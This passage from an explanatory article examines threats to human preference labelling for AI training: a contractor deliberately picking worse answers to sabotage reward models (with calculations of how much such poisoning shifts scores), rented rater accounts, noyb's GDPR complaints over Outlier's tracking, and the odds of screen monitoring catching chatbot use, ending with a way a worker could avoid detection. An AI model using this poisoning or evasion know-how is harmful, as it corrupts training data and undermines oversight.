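Banning AI does not guarantee that people will label carefully. Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies and sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training. At other times, the contractor ignored the answers and chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

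That doubt is reasonable on a large project. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, so that a reward model trained on their labels scores it 1.10 higher than the other. If saboteurs supply 5% of the labels and always pick the worse answer, the better one is chosen 71% of the time and the gap in scores falls to 0.91. If they pick at random, the gap falls only to 1.03. Saboteurs who always pick the worse answer would have to supply more than a third of the labels to make the reward model score it higher.

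On a specialised project with five raters of equal output, two saboteurs would exceed that limit. But they would be fairly easy to catch, unlike workers who copy a good chatbot, because they would fail any test item with an obvious answer. This kind of sabotage also only weakens the preferences that honest raters share, and does not teach the model a chatbot's preferences.

For a given comparison, an honest label from a well-tested model would be worth more than this contractor's label. Human labels are valuable because someone considered the question independently of the model, and neither a detector nor an identity check can confirm that this happened.

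The sabotage story has only one source, who is anonymous, and neither it nor the dismissals show that a released model got worse. A developer could test for this by training one reward model with the dismissed contractors' labels and another without them, then comparing the resulting chatbots. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the labels nor the training system. If the chatbots differed, the developer would still have to separate the effect of AI use from the effect of ordinary carelessness by the same contractors.

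### Accounts for sale

Companies also have to know who is doing the work. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* followed Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people offered to sell or rent accounts on Outlier, Prolific and other platforms. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so a European or American account is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. The buyer connects through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from a home in another country. In a rental, the owner and the worker split the pay.

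The reporters advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of the earnings, and six people from Kenya spoke to them. One said a Canadian owner already gave him half. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These claims come from people looking for business, and part of the market is fraudulent. The reporters paid one seller $100 and never received an account. Still, some applicants supplied screenshots of their work, and an Outlier worker in Germany said the company had begun banning many more people.

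Account trading is also a form of substitution, with one person standing in for another. A human may still have produced the label, but the developer is wrong about the rater's qualifications and country. If one person controls nine accounts, the developer may mistake that person's repeated opinion for a majority vote of nine raters.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every worker must pass an identity check, and that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection. A single check at sign-up does little to stop account rentals, because the real owner can pass it and then hand over the password. Outlier therefore has a reason to repeat the checks, although this doesn't establish how often they are justified. Identity checks also don't stop a verified worker from consulting a chatbot.

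### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed five complaints about Outlier under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the platform has more than 900,000 freelancers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint represents one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

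Noyb's five complaints against Scale AI concern tracking, identity checks and workers' access to their own data. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that up to 19 trackers allegedly follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company, Persona, and the complaints allege that Outlier repeats these checks without explanation. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that four workers asked for their personal data and, according to noyb, received no answer.

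Only some of this monitoring could help enforce an AI ban. noyb also alleges that trackers belonging to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook received information about workers, which would not help detect chatbot use. Keystroke records, however, gave researchers in the field studies some of their best evidence that a worker had not typed a written answer. Such records can also be among the most intrusive.

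Rijo reports that Scale AI told The Register the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. According to Popular AI, the company told Reuters that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and make payments accurate. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by 28 October, and Popular AI reported on 3 November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

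Outlier also has a program that records workers' screens on some projects. According to an August 2026 notice described by Popular AI, the program takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other browser tabs, private messages and notifications. Scale AI says it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. It also says workers start the program themselves and may refuse, but those who refuse cannot do paid work on projects that require it.

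That choice matters legally, because consent under the GDPR must be freely given. For screen monitoring, Scale AI relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent. This legal basis requires weighing a company's needs against the rights of the people it monitors. Preventing fraud is a real need, but regulators would have to decide whether taking a screenshot every minute is a proportionate way to meet it.

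The program could catch a worker who uses AI carelessly fairly quickly. If a worker opens a chatbot on the monitored screen for 20 seconds per task, at random times, images taken once a minute have a one-in-three chance of showing it during any given task. Over ten tasks, the chance of at least one such image is about 98%.

Monitoring may also catch honest people. A thirty-hour work week produces about 1,800 images. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 10,000, it would flag an honest worker every five or six weeks on average. Under the notice, an automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single image is enough. A worker who photographs two answers with a phone, asks a chatbot which is better and clicks on its choice would leave only an ordinary rating on the monitored screen.
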